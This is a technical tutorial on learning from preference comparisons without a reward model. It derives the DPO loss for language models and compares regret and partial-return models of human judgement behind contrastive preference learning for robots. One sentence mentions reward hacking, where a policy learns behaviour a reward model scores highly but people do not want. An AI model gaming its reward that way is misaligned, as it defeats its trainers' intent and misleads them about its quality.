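# Learning from comparisons without a reward model: direct preference optimisation in language models and contrastive preference learning in robots

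## What does it mean to learn from comparisons without a reward model?

Preference learning trains an AI system on records of which of two behaviours a judge preferred. It suits tasks where people can recognise good behaviour more easily than they can define or demonstrate it. Engineers usually first fit a separate neural network, the reward model, to the judge's choices, and then train the system to produce behaviour that this network scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), for language models, and contrastive preference learning (CPL), for robots, skip the reward model and train the system directly on the comparisons.

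For a language model, a comparison is between two answers to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt answer tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer one expresses sympathy and suggests a single practice run and rest. The judge marks the better answer, and the record holds the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. It doesn't show how much better the chosen answer was or which sentence decided the choice.

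For a robot, the judge compares two short clips of motion. For example, one clip might show a simulated arm gripping a drawer handle and pulling, while the other shows the gripper drifting past the handle. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) used this drawer task, from the MetaWorld robotics benchmark, with clips of 64 steps. The judge was a program that computed its choices from a network already trained to do the task well. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the judges were contractors, who compared clips of one to two seconds and took three to five seconds per comparison on average.

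### The basic terms

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving numerical rewards. A *state* is the situation at one moment, such as the positions of the arm and the drawer or a camera image of them. An *action* is what the system does in a state, such as sending a motor command. A *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s, and in both fields it is a neural network. A *segment* is a short run of consecutive states and actions, like the 64-step drawer clip.

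A language model is already a policy. Its state is the text so far, its action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. But Lambert points out that preference training usually treats the whole answer as one action, with the prompt as the state. The episode ends after that action because the answer does not determine which prompt comes next. This simplification doesn't work for the drawer clip, where each movement changes the situation in which the arm makes its next one.

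A *reward* r(s,a) is a number for how desirable an action is in a state. For example, the arm might earn 1 when the drawer opens and 0 at every other step. The *return* is the sum of rewards over time, and the *partial return* is the sum within one segment. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, gives a reward t steps away a weight of γ^t, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, opening the drawer 64 steps from now is worth 0.53 now. Training on single answers usually sets γ to 1, which means no discounting.

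The *value* V(s) of a state is the expected return from following a policy from that state. Q(s,a) is the expected return if the next action is a and the policy chooses every action after that. The *advantage* is the difference between them, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). If a gripper resting on the handle has a value of 0.8 under the best possible policy, and letting go would cut the expected return to 0.5, then letting go has an *optimal advantage*, written A\*, of −0.3. The best action has an optimal advantage of 0. *Regret* is the sum of these shortfalls over a segment, and CPL assumes that judges respond to regret. In the single-answer case, the value of the prompt is the average reward of the policy's answers, and the advantage of the warm answer is its reward minus that average.

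The last of the basic quantities measures how far training has moved a policy. The *KL divergence* from a distribution Q to a distribution P is

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The fixed starting model is called the *reference policy*. If it gives the blunt and the warm answer a probability of 0.5 each, and training shifts these to 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence of the new policy from the reference policy is 0.37. If training changes nothing, the divergence is zero.

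### From choices to scores

Judges are inconsistent, so a method needs some account of how quality turns into choices. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option a score and makes the probability of a choice depend on the gap between the scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

If two options have equal scores, each has a probability of 0.5 of being preferred. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring option's probability is 0.73, and with a gap of 3 it is 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points predicts who will win. Because only the difference matters, adding 10 to both scores leaves the probability unchanged, so we cannot tell from comparisons where the zero of the scale lies.

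In practice engineers use the formula in reverse, starting from the choices and looking for scores that make them as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the formula assigned to the actual choice. If the scores put the chosen answer ahead by 1, the loss is 0.31. If they put it behind by 1, the loss is 1.31, and training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's.

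For robot clips, Christiano and colleagues scored each segment by its partial return. They also adjusted the plain formula, which predicts near-unanimity when the gap in scores is large, because people occasionally press the wrong button however obvious the choice. They assumed a 10% chance that the judge answers at random, which caps the predicted agreement at 95%.

### The two-stage method

The established approach fits an explicit reward model and then trains a policy on it. Most people know it as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. For language models, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe a sequence along these lines:

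1. Engineers fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers. A frozen copy of the result becomes the reference policy.
2. The fine-tuned model produces two answers to each of many prompts, and people mark the better one.
3. Engineers fit a reward model to those marks with the Bradley-Terry loss. This network is often a copy of the fine-tuned model with an extra layer that outputs a single number.
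4. The policy generates fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. This step repeats many times.

Steps 2 and 3 make up the reward-modelling stage, and step 4 is the reinforcement-learning stage. Step 4 maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref}\right),$$

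where x is the prompt, y the answer and β the price of moving away from the reference policy. The penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only for text like the text it has seen. Without it the policy can also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. For a sense of scale, Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe ChatGPT followed, used about 10,000 examples for the initial fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

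Christiano and colleagues ran the robot version as a continuous loop. The policy acted in a simulator, people compared pairs of clips of its recent behaviour, and the reward model was trained on their answers while the policy kept training against it. Later robot studies often use only recordings. The usual baseline in these studies, P-IQL, learns a reward model from the compared segments, uses it to assign a reward to each recorded step, and then trains a policy with implicit Q-learning, an algorithm that needs no new data from the robot.

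### Why drop the reward model?

One motive for removing the reward model was to reduce the number of networks. *OPPO* (2025), a paper on speeding up PPO for language models, lists four in the training loop: the policy, the reward model, the reference policy and a network that estimates values. P-IQL needs a reward function, a Q-function, a value function and a policy. CPL and DPO train only the policy, though DPO also keeps the frozen reference policy for comparison.

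Sampling during training takes time as well as memory. A language model writes one token after another, so a 500-token answer takes 500 sequential steps. When the answer already exists, the model can process all its tokens in parallel. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) shows in a formal analysis that PPO includes sequential generation in every round of training. DPO omits this step, so it runs much like ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

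Reinforcement learning itself is also unstable. If the drawer opens at step 60, the algorithm has to work out which of the earlier movements helped to open it. Hejna and colleagues describe two problems with this. Estimates of how to change the policy vary widely between batches of experience, and methods that learn values rely partly on their own earlier estimates, so errors can compound. In their robot experiments, PPO was also very sensitive to the weight on the KL penalty. Hejna and colleagues were promoting an alternative, but *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists much the same problems for language models, along with reward hacking, in which the policy learns behaviour that the reward model scores highly but people do not want.

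Another complaint is that the learned rewards are often wrong. An, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, plotted predicted against true rewards for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and found that the reward model missed much of the true structure. They suggest that a person may judge a clip by one part and ignore the rest, whereas the standard formula adds up the rewards from every step. This seems a weaker reason to drop the reward model than the computation needed to run it. A direct method learns from the same comparisons, usually through some version of the Bradley-Terry formula, so a false assumption about how people judge can carry over into the policy. A direct method does remove the separate network that reinforcement learning could exploit.

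### What "reward-free" means here

Here "reward-free" means learning without a separate network that scores behaviour, but the theory still includes a reward. Rafailov and colleagues assume that a hidden reward generates people's choices between answers. Hejna and colleagues use what they call a reward-free decision process, but define the goal as maximising an expert's reward function, which the learner never observes.

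DPO training also produces an *implicit reward* for each answer, calculated by subtracting the answer's log-probability under the reference policy from its log-probability under the trained policy and multiplying the difference by β. If β is 0.1 and training has made an answer ten times as likely, its implicit reward is 0.23. This number is only meaningful for comparing answers to the same prompt. In CPL, the log-probability of an action stands in for its optimal advantage.

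A "reward-free" method can still use an auxiliary network. An and colleagues first train a preference predictor, which takes two whole segments and predicts which one the judge would choose, and then use it to label more pairs. Hejna and colleagues used the same idea in tests with only 100 or 500 human comparisons. Such a predictor gives no reward for a single step, so a reinforcement-learning algorithm has nothing to maximise in the ordinary way.

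Reinforcement learning has two older uses of the phrase that mean something else. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) introduced reward-free exploration, in which an agent explores first and receives a reward function afterwards. For example, a robot arm might spend a day moving about its workspace before someone specifies a reward for opening or closing a drawer. The agent must be able to compute a near-optimal policy for whichever reward it is given. This approach uses no comparisons, and the agent eventually receives an explicit reward.

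Reward-free representation learning applies the same idea to recorded data. A network first learns a general description of how situations lead to one another, and a reward supplied later specifies the task. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) combines this with preference learning by using comparisons instead of a reward to specify the task. The method therefore also avoids an explicit reward model, but "reward-free" in the title refers to the earlier training on unlabelled recordings.

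### Offline learning

In their original forms, DPO and CPL are also *offline*, meaning that they learn from a fixed dataset and nobody generates or labels new behaviour during training. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) likewise defines the term for reinforcement learning as using previously collected data without collecting more. "Offline" is narrower than "off-policy", which means that a method can learn from behaviour other than its own. Off-policy methods often keep gathering data, as *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes. Offline learning is appealing in robotics because trial and error on a real arm is slow and can be dangerous.

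Being offline and doing without a reward model are separate properties. P-IQL is offline but has a reward model. Liu and colleagues list many online variants of DPO, which generate new answers during training. PPO on a language model is a mixed case, because the human comparisons may stay fixed while the policy generates new answers for the reward model to score.

| Method | Separate reward model | New behaviour during training | Networks |
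|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (language) | Yes | Yes | Policy, reference, reward, value |
| P-IQL (robots) | Yes | No | Policy, reward, Q, value |
| DPO (language) | No | No | Policy, reference |
| CPL (robots) | No | No | Policy |

### A short chronology

The idea of learning a policy directly from preferences is older than DPO and CPL. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) traces it to work from 2012 and 2013. In June 2017, Christiano and colleagues applied the two-stage method to deep neural networks and taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback. Researchers began applying the two-stage method to language models in 2019, and ChatGPT made it famous. An and colleagues published their direct method for control tasks in January 2023, followed by DPO in May and CPL in October. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert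 writes that reinforcement learning still wins out for language models, despite the simplicity of DPO and its relatives.

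## How does direct preference optimisation train a language model?

DPO starts from the same objective that PPO maximises in the two-stage method, which is the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The solution to this problem can be written as an exact formula that relates the reward of each answer to a ratio of two probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues put that ratio into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the reward. This produced a loss that engineers can calculate from the policy, the reference policy and the recorded comparisons.

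### The best policy for a known reward

Suppose for now that we know the reward r(x,y) of every answer y to a prompt x. The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own answers, so the objective for one prompt is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}\right].$$

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation, and writing r/β as log exp(r/β) lets us move the reward inside the logarithm:

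$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator is positive for every answer, but its values don't add up to 1, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Dividing by their total, Z(x), makes it one:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{ref}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{ref}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence from π\* to π, minus log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π\*. This solution is older than DPO, and Rafailov and colleagues cite a 2007 paper on robot control as one of its sources. Xiao and Zhu (2026) go through the same algebra more slowly in *Foundations of Large Language Models*.

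Take a prompt with only three possible answers, and set β to 1:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × e^reward | Optimal probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1 | 1.087 | 0.644 | 0.477 |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.237 | −0.523 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.119 | −0.523 |

The fourth column adds up to Z = 1.687, and dividing each entry by this total gives the optimal probabilities. B and C have the same reward, so B stays twice as probable as C, as in the reference policy. We can check the solution against two simpler policies. Leaving the reference policy unchanged gives an expected reward of 0.4 with no penalty. Always choosing answer A gives a reward of 1 but a penalty of 0.916, which leaves 0.084. The optimal policy has an expected reward of 0.644 and a penalty of 0.121, which leaves 0.523.

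### Reading the reward off the policy

For a real language model nobody can calculate Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 different answers of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues therefore used the solution in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

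In the example, log Z is 0.523. Adding it to A's log-ratio of 0.477 gives A's reward, 1, and adding it to B's log-ratio of −0.523 gives B's reward, 0. But we can find the gap between the two rewards without knowing Z by subtracting the log-ratios: 0.477 − (−0.523) = 1.

The gap is all that the Bradley-Terry model needs. Both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and it disappears when we subtract one from the other. Let σ be the logistic function, y_w the preferred answer, y_l the rejected one, and ρ\*(y) the log-ratio from the table, log(π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Then

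$$P(y_w\succ y_l\,|\,x)=\sigma\big(\beta\,\rho^*(y_w)-\beta\,\rho^*(y_l)\big).$$

For A against B this is σ(1) = 0.731, the same probability that the rewards give directly.

Z(x) also cancels when the judge ranks more than two answers. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry, treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the judge picks the best answer, then the best of those that remain, and so on. Z(x) cancels from the probability of each choice.

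### The loss

DPO replaces the unknown π\* with the network in training, π_θ, and looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l|x)}\right)\right].$$

This is the loss for fitting a reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's score. Each comparison requires four log-probabilities, those of the two answers under the policy and under the reference policy.

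For the user who is panicking about a presentation, suppose training has raised the log-probability of the warm answer from −60 to −58 and lowered that of the blunt answer from −40 to −41. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, so the margin is 0.3. The policy's predicted probability that the judge prefers the warm answer is 0.574, and the loss is 0.554. Before training, both implicit rewards were zero, so the predicted probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.693.

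In the full procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the reference policy writes the pairs of answers, but in practice engineers often reuse a public dataset. If the model that wrote the dataset's answers is available, it serves as the reference policy. If not, Rafailov and colleagues first make a reference policy by fine-tuning a model on the preferred answers alone, so that it is more likely to produce text like that in the dataset. They did this for a set of 170,000 dialogues whose answers came from an unknown model.

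### What one training step does

Write r̂_w and r̂_l for the implicit rewards of the preferred and the rejected answer, and p_w and p_l for their probabilities under the policy. The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)\,(\nabla_\theta\log p_w-\nabla_\theta\log p_l)\big].$$

Training moves against the gradient, which raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected answer. The σ term weights each pair by the probability that the implicit rewards currently assign to the wrong choice. At the start of training, every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight falls to 0.12 if the preferred answer's implicit reward is 2 higher than the rejected answer's, and rises to 0.88 if it is 2 lower. Pairs that the policy still orders wrongly therefore have the most influence.

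Rafailov and colleagues also tried a baseline called unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one without this weight. When they asked the resulting model to summarise Reddit posts, it wrote the word "when" over and over. They attribute this to unconstrained minimisation, since a log-probability has no lower limit and training can keep lowering it for rejected answers indefinitely.

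The weight also determines where DPO settles. Suppose many judges compare A with B, and 73.1% choose A. At the optimum, each vote for A pushes the policy towards A with a weight of 0.269, and each vote for B pushes it towards B with a weight of 0.731. Multiplying each weight by its share of the votes gives about 0.197 in both directions, so the pushes cancel out.

This balance depends on repeated judgements of the same pair. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, point out that most datasets at the time used one judge per pair or published only the majority's choice. If the only recorded vote is for A, there is no vote for B to limit the margin, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the same warning for data in which nearly all the labels agree.

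Each pair pushes the model to make the preferred answer more likely, but different answers share the same network parameters, so an update on one also changes the probabilities of others. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that one step on an isolated pair made the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with hardly any effect on unrelated text. On larger datasets, similarities in meaning between answers complicated the result.

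The preferred answer can become less probable while the loss falls, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls more. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement and found it even when training on one prompt with one-token answers. When the two tokens had similar meanings, the tokens that gained the most probability were often opposite in meaning to the preferred one. Displacement is common enough that *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to drive both probabilities towards zero. It does no harm if the probability moves to equally good answers, but the loss on that pair doesn't control where it goes.

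### What β and the reference policy do

In the three-answer example, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 raises the optimal probability of A from 0.644 to over 0.999, while raising β to 5 lowers it to 0.449. Chen and colleagues derive a formula that shows the effect in terms of votes. If a share α of judges prefers y_w, the optimum satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi^*(y_l|x)}=\frac{\pi_{ref}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l|x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

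Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts. If 60% of judges prefer an answer, a β of 0.1 multiplies its probability relative to the rejected answer by 58, and a β of 0.5 multiplies it by 2.25. A 200-token answer becomes 58 times more probable if the probability of each token rises by only about 2%. The theory doesn't give a best value for β. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, the best value depends on the quality of the comparisons, the strength of the reference model and how far the policy should move, so engineers have to find it by experiment.

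The reference policy is the baseline for each implicit reward. DPO never calculates a KL divergence during training. As Liu and colleagues note, the loss constrains the model only implicitly, through the reference probabilities. Some later methods drop the reference policy. SimPO, for example, scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and requires the preferred answer to outscore the other by a set margin. Such methods save memory but need another way to keep training stable.

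The loss measures how the policy's probabilities have changed from the reference model's, so a policy can satisfy a comparison and still favour the rejected answer. In the presentation example, the implicit rewards rank the warm answer higher, but the blunt answer is still about 24 million times as probable, with a log probability of −41 against −58. Length is part of the reason, since every extra token lowers an answer's total probability. Chen and colleagues measured how often preference-trained models gave the preferred answer the higher probability. Zephyr-7B-DPO, an open model, did this for 42% of the pairs in one validation set, or 54% after adjusting for length. Their formula implies that perfect training at a typical β would have reached 99%, or 98% after adjusting for length. They argue that DPO rarely corrects the order of a pair that the reference model ranks wrongly.

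Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, go further and conclude that DPO and the two-stage method share an objective only if the optimal policy makes the preferred answer the more probable one. Suppose the reference policy makes the rejected answer ten times as probable as the preferred one, the reward gap is 1 and β is 1. The optimum then still makes the rejected answer 3.7 times as probable. The example is correct, but it doesn't show a difference between the methods, because the algebra behind DPO holds whichever answer the optimum favours, and Yang and colleagues grant that the two-stage optimum has the same property. They also note that DPO training gives a pair less weight as the policy moves away from the reference, even while the policy still favours the rejected answer, and this point is more specific to DPO.

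### The equivalence theorem

The derivation began with a reward and ended with a policy, which leaves open whether some rewards have no matching policy. Rafailov and colleagues show that none are missing. They call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+f(x).$$

Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt, for example, does not change the predicted preferences, because they depend only on the difference between two answers' rewards. It does not change the optimal policy either. The policy is π_ref·exp(r/β) divided by Z(x), and adding any amount f(x) that depends only on the prompt x multiplies both by exp(f(x)/β), which cancels.

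By the theorem, if β is positive and the reference policy gives every answer some probability, each family of equivalent rewards contains exactly one member of the form β log(π/π_ref), where π is a valid policy. This member is the one with Z(x) = 1. In the example, we find it by subtracting 0.523 from each reward, which leaves 0.477, −0.523 and −0.523, the log-ratios in the table. There can't be a second, because after adding any nonzero f(x), the policy's probabilities would no longer add up to 1.

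Writing the reward as a log-ratio therefore loses no information that comparisons could have revealed. With unlimited data, a flexible enough network and perfect training, DPO and the two-stage method arrive at the same policy. The theorem does not establish how close either method gets to that policy with a few thousand comparisons and imperfect training. DPO also cannot recover the prompt-dependent term f(x), so implicit rewards for different prompts are not comparable.

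Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) give a result for imperfect training in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. They measure the share of comparisons in which the policy has shifted the probability ratio between two answers towards the one the judge chose. If the expected loss on new comparisons is within 0.01 of the lowest that any predictor could reach, this share is within about 14 percentage points of the best possible. They caution that the measure doesn't establish that the policy's own answers have improved.

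### The assumptions

DPO needs preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model, which is a stronger condition than consistent ordering. Wills and colleagues express it through the log-odds of each choice, log(p/(1−p)). For any three answers, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero. Suppose 73% of judges prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, so each choice has log-odds of 1. The model then requires log-odds of 2 for A over C, which means 88% of judges. If only 73% prefer A to C, the order is still consistent, but no set of scores fits all three figures, and a larger network doesn't help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that preferences can also form a cycle when a different quality decides each comparison.

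Disagreement between judges causes a related problem, because DPO fits one set of implicit rewards to everyone. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example in which 90% of people slightly favour one answer, with a reward of 1 against 0.5 for the alternative, and the other 10% find it offensive, with a reward of −10 against 0.5. The first answer has a lower average reward than the alternative, −0.1 against 0.5, but DPO ranks it higher because judges drawn at random choose it in 56% of comparisons. An explicit reward model fitted to the same votes with the same formula would also rank it higher. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that working out which groups the judges belong to requires rankings of at least three answers, so comparing pairs is not enough.

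Both answers in a pair must also respond to the same prompt. Otherwise, the loss would contain the difference between the two prompts' values of β log Z, which is impractical to calculate. Collecting two answers to the same prompt is easy with a chatbot, but two clips of a robot may start from different states.

The derivation also treats the whole answer as a single action with a single reward, although the same loss can be interpreted token by token. It assumes that the policy can be any distribution over answers, but a real network can represent only some of these distributions. If the network can't represent the optimal one, the theorem no longer guarantees that DPO finds the same policy as the two-stage method.

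Finally, the comparisons have to cover the answers that matter. If judges only compare A with B, a policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.30, 0.11 and 0.59 has the same loss as the optimum, because A is still about 2.7 times as probable as B. But that policy gives most of its probability to C, which no judge has seen and which has a reward of 0.

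## Do people judge behaviour by the reward it collects or by how good its decisions are?

The Bradley-Terry formula turns scores into choice probabilities, but it doesn't specify what the scores measure. A robot clip contains many actions and often ends before the task does, so a method needs a rule for combining the actions into one score. Christiano and colleagues added up the rewards in the clip, and most later work did the same. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed adding up each action's regret, which is how much worse it is than the best action available. CPL uses this rule.

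### The two models

For two segments ζ₁ and ζ₂ of equal length, the partial-return model is

$$P(\zeta_1\succ\zeta_2)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{\zeta_1} r(s_t,a_t)-\sum_{\zeta_2} r(s_t,a_t)\Big),$$

with no discounting. The regret model replaces each reward with the optimal advantage A\*, which is 0 for the best action:

$$\text{regret}(\zeta)=-\sum_{\zeta}A^*(s_t,a_t),\qquad P(\zeta_1\succ\zeta_2)=\sigma\big(\text{regret}(\zeta_2)-\text{regret}(\zeta_1)\big).$$

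Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with a grid world in which every move earns a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. The agent makes two moves towards the goal in one segment and two moves away from it in the other. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model gives each a 0.50 probability of being preferred.

The two segments have different regrets. From a square d moves from the goal, the best possible return is −d. A move towards the goal has a reward of −1 and leaves d − 1 moves to make, so the best return is still −d and the regret is 0. A move away also has a reward of −1 but leaves d + 1 moves, so the best return falls to −(d + 2) and the regret is 2. The regrets of the two segments are therefore 0 and 4, and under the regret model the probability that people prefer the better one is σ(4) = 0.98.

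In another of their examples, a car is moving at high speed near a brick wall. In one clip it heads for the wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends. In the other it starts on course for a crash but escapes with a scrape. Suppose a crash has a reward of −100, a scrape −1 and everything else 0. The partial return is 0 for the first clip and −1 for the second, so the partial-return model gives a probability of 0.73 that people prefer the first. The regret model gives a probability close to 1 that they prefer the second, because the first car went from safety to a certain loss of 100, while the second did as well as it could from where it started.

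The same problem arises whenever rewards come late. If the drawer task gives a reward only when the drawer opens, the clip of the gripper pulling the handle and the clip of it drifting past both have a partial return of 0, unless the drawer opens before the clip ends. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) plotted 5,000 samples from a MetaWorld task in which an arm picks objects from a bin. Most of the reward came when the arm completed the task, while the regret was spread more evenly over the time steps.

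### When the two models agree

Regret has a simpler form in a deterministic task, where each action leads to exactly one next state. In that case Q\*(s_t,a_t) = r_t + V\*(s_{t+1}), so the regret of a single step is V\*(s_t) − r_t − V\*(s_{t+1}). When we add up the steps, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. For a segment of k steps this leaves

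$$\text{regret}(\zeta)=V^*(s_0)-\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} r_t+V^*(s_k)\Big).$$

Regret is thus the best return available at the start, minus the sum of the reward collected and the best return still available at the end. For example, if the agent in the grid world starts five moves from the goal and moves away twice, its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, as before.

Partial return is one part of this formula, so in a deterministic task the models differ only in the terms for the start and end states. They agree if the two segments also start in the same state and end in terminal states. The start values then cancel, and the end values are zero because no further reward is possible. Two answers to one prompt meet these conditions if the episode ends with the answer, but two robot clips cut from the middle of longer recordings usually don't.

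If chance affects the result of an action, the two models can make different predictions even about complete episodes. For example, a lottery ticket that costs 1 and has a one in 10,000 chance of paying 1,000 loses 0.9 on average. A clip of someone buying the winning ticket has a partial return of 999 and a regret of 0.9, while a clip of someone walking past the shop scores 0 on both. The partial-return model predicts that almost all judges prefer the winner's clip, while the regret model predicts that 71% prefer the clip of the person who walked past.

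### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

Suppose a judge follows one of these models exactly and compares every possible pair of segments as often as we like. Knox and colleagues call the model *identifiable* if every reward function that best fits those choices has the same optimal policies as the judge's own reward function. They prove that the regret model is identifiable and that the partial-return model, in general, is not.

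The proof for regret starts from the fact that a segment has zero regret if every action in it is optimal, and positive regret otherwise. The judge therefore ranks the optimal segments above all others. Together, these segments contain every optimal action in every state, and any policy that chooses only those actions is optimal. A reward function that reproduces the judge's choices must produce the same ranking, and so the same optimal actions. The proof holds whether the judge always chooses the segment with lower regret or only tends to.

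Judgements based on partial return can lose information in three situations, one of which is when the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose an agent chooses between a safe action that earns 0 and a risky one that has equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. The risky action is better if the prize is 11, because it earns 0.5 on average, but worse if the prize is 9, because it loses 0.5 on average. In both cases, a judge who always prefers the higher partial return ranks a win above the safe result and the safe result above a loss. The labels are identical, so no algorithm can work out from them which action to take.

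Someone who judges by regret would give different labels in the two cases. With a prize of 11, taking the risk is the right decision even when it ends in a loss, so they would prefer both risky segments to the safe one. With a prize of 9, they would prefer the safe segment to both risky ones.

The problem can arise even without chance. Suppose an agent can leave a room directly for a reward of −3 or take a two-step detour. The detour is better if each step earns −1 (−2 in total) and worse if each earns −2 (−4 in total). A judge who compares the rewards of single steps prefers a detour step to the direct exit in both cases.

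Random errors would help here, because their frequency depends on how far apart the rewards are. In the prize example, a judge following the noisy partial-return model would choose the safe result over a win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize were 11, and about once in 8,000 if it were 9. Knox and colleagues think an algorithm shouldn't have to rely on this, since it works only if the judge's errors have exactly the assumed form.

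Errors in people's choices don't help in tasks whose episodes vary in length. Adding the same constant to the reward of every step raises the partial return of two equally long segments by the same amount, so the predicted choices stay the same, but the optimal policy may change. In the grid world, adding 2 changes the reward for each move from -1 to 1, which makes avoiding the goal forever the best policy. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why researchers often force every episode to have the same length.

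The discount factor is also impossible to recover from one-step segments compared by reward. For example, an agent might have to choose between taking a reward of 1 and stopping, or taking nothing now and earning 2 at the next step. Waiting is better if the discount factor is 0.9, because the later reward is then worth 1.8, but worse if the factor is 0.4, because it is then worth 0.8. Comparing single steps by reward shows only that 2 is better than 1 and 1 is better than 0. Regret depends on the discount factor even for a single step, because it includes the value of what comes next.

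These results concern the information in the labels, which can be hard to extract. To fit a reward function under the regret model, an algorithm needs the optimal values for each reward function it considers, which in principle means solving the whole task again after every update. Knox and colleagues approximated these values. They prepared a set of policies in advance and recorded how much of each rewarded feature, such as coins or road surface, each policy would encounter on average. For any candidate reward, they could then quickly calculate the value of every stored policy and use roughly the highest. This worked with six features, but they acknowledge that it may be difficult in complex tasks.

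### How people actually chose

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge how a delivery van moved around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 and hitting a sheep cost 50, and either one ended the episode. Each move cost 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick. Collecting a coin added 1, and hitting a roadblock subtracted 1. The instructions presented these rewards as dollars, and participants practised driving the van before judging it. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, mostly three moves long.

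The researchers discarded data from 58 participants who did poorly on a comprehension test and 35 who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. This left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. Removing almost two-thirds of the participants is a severe filter, but it doesn't obviously favour the regret model, because hitting a sheep is a terrible choice under both models.

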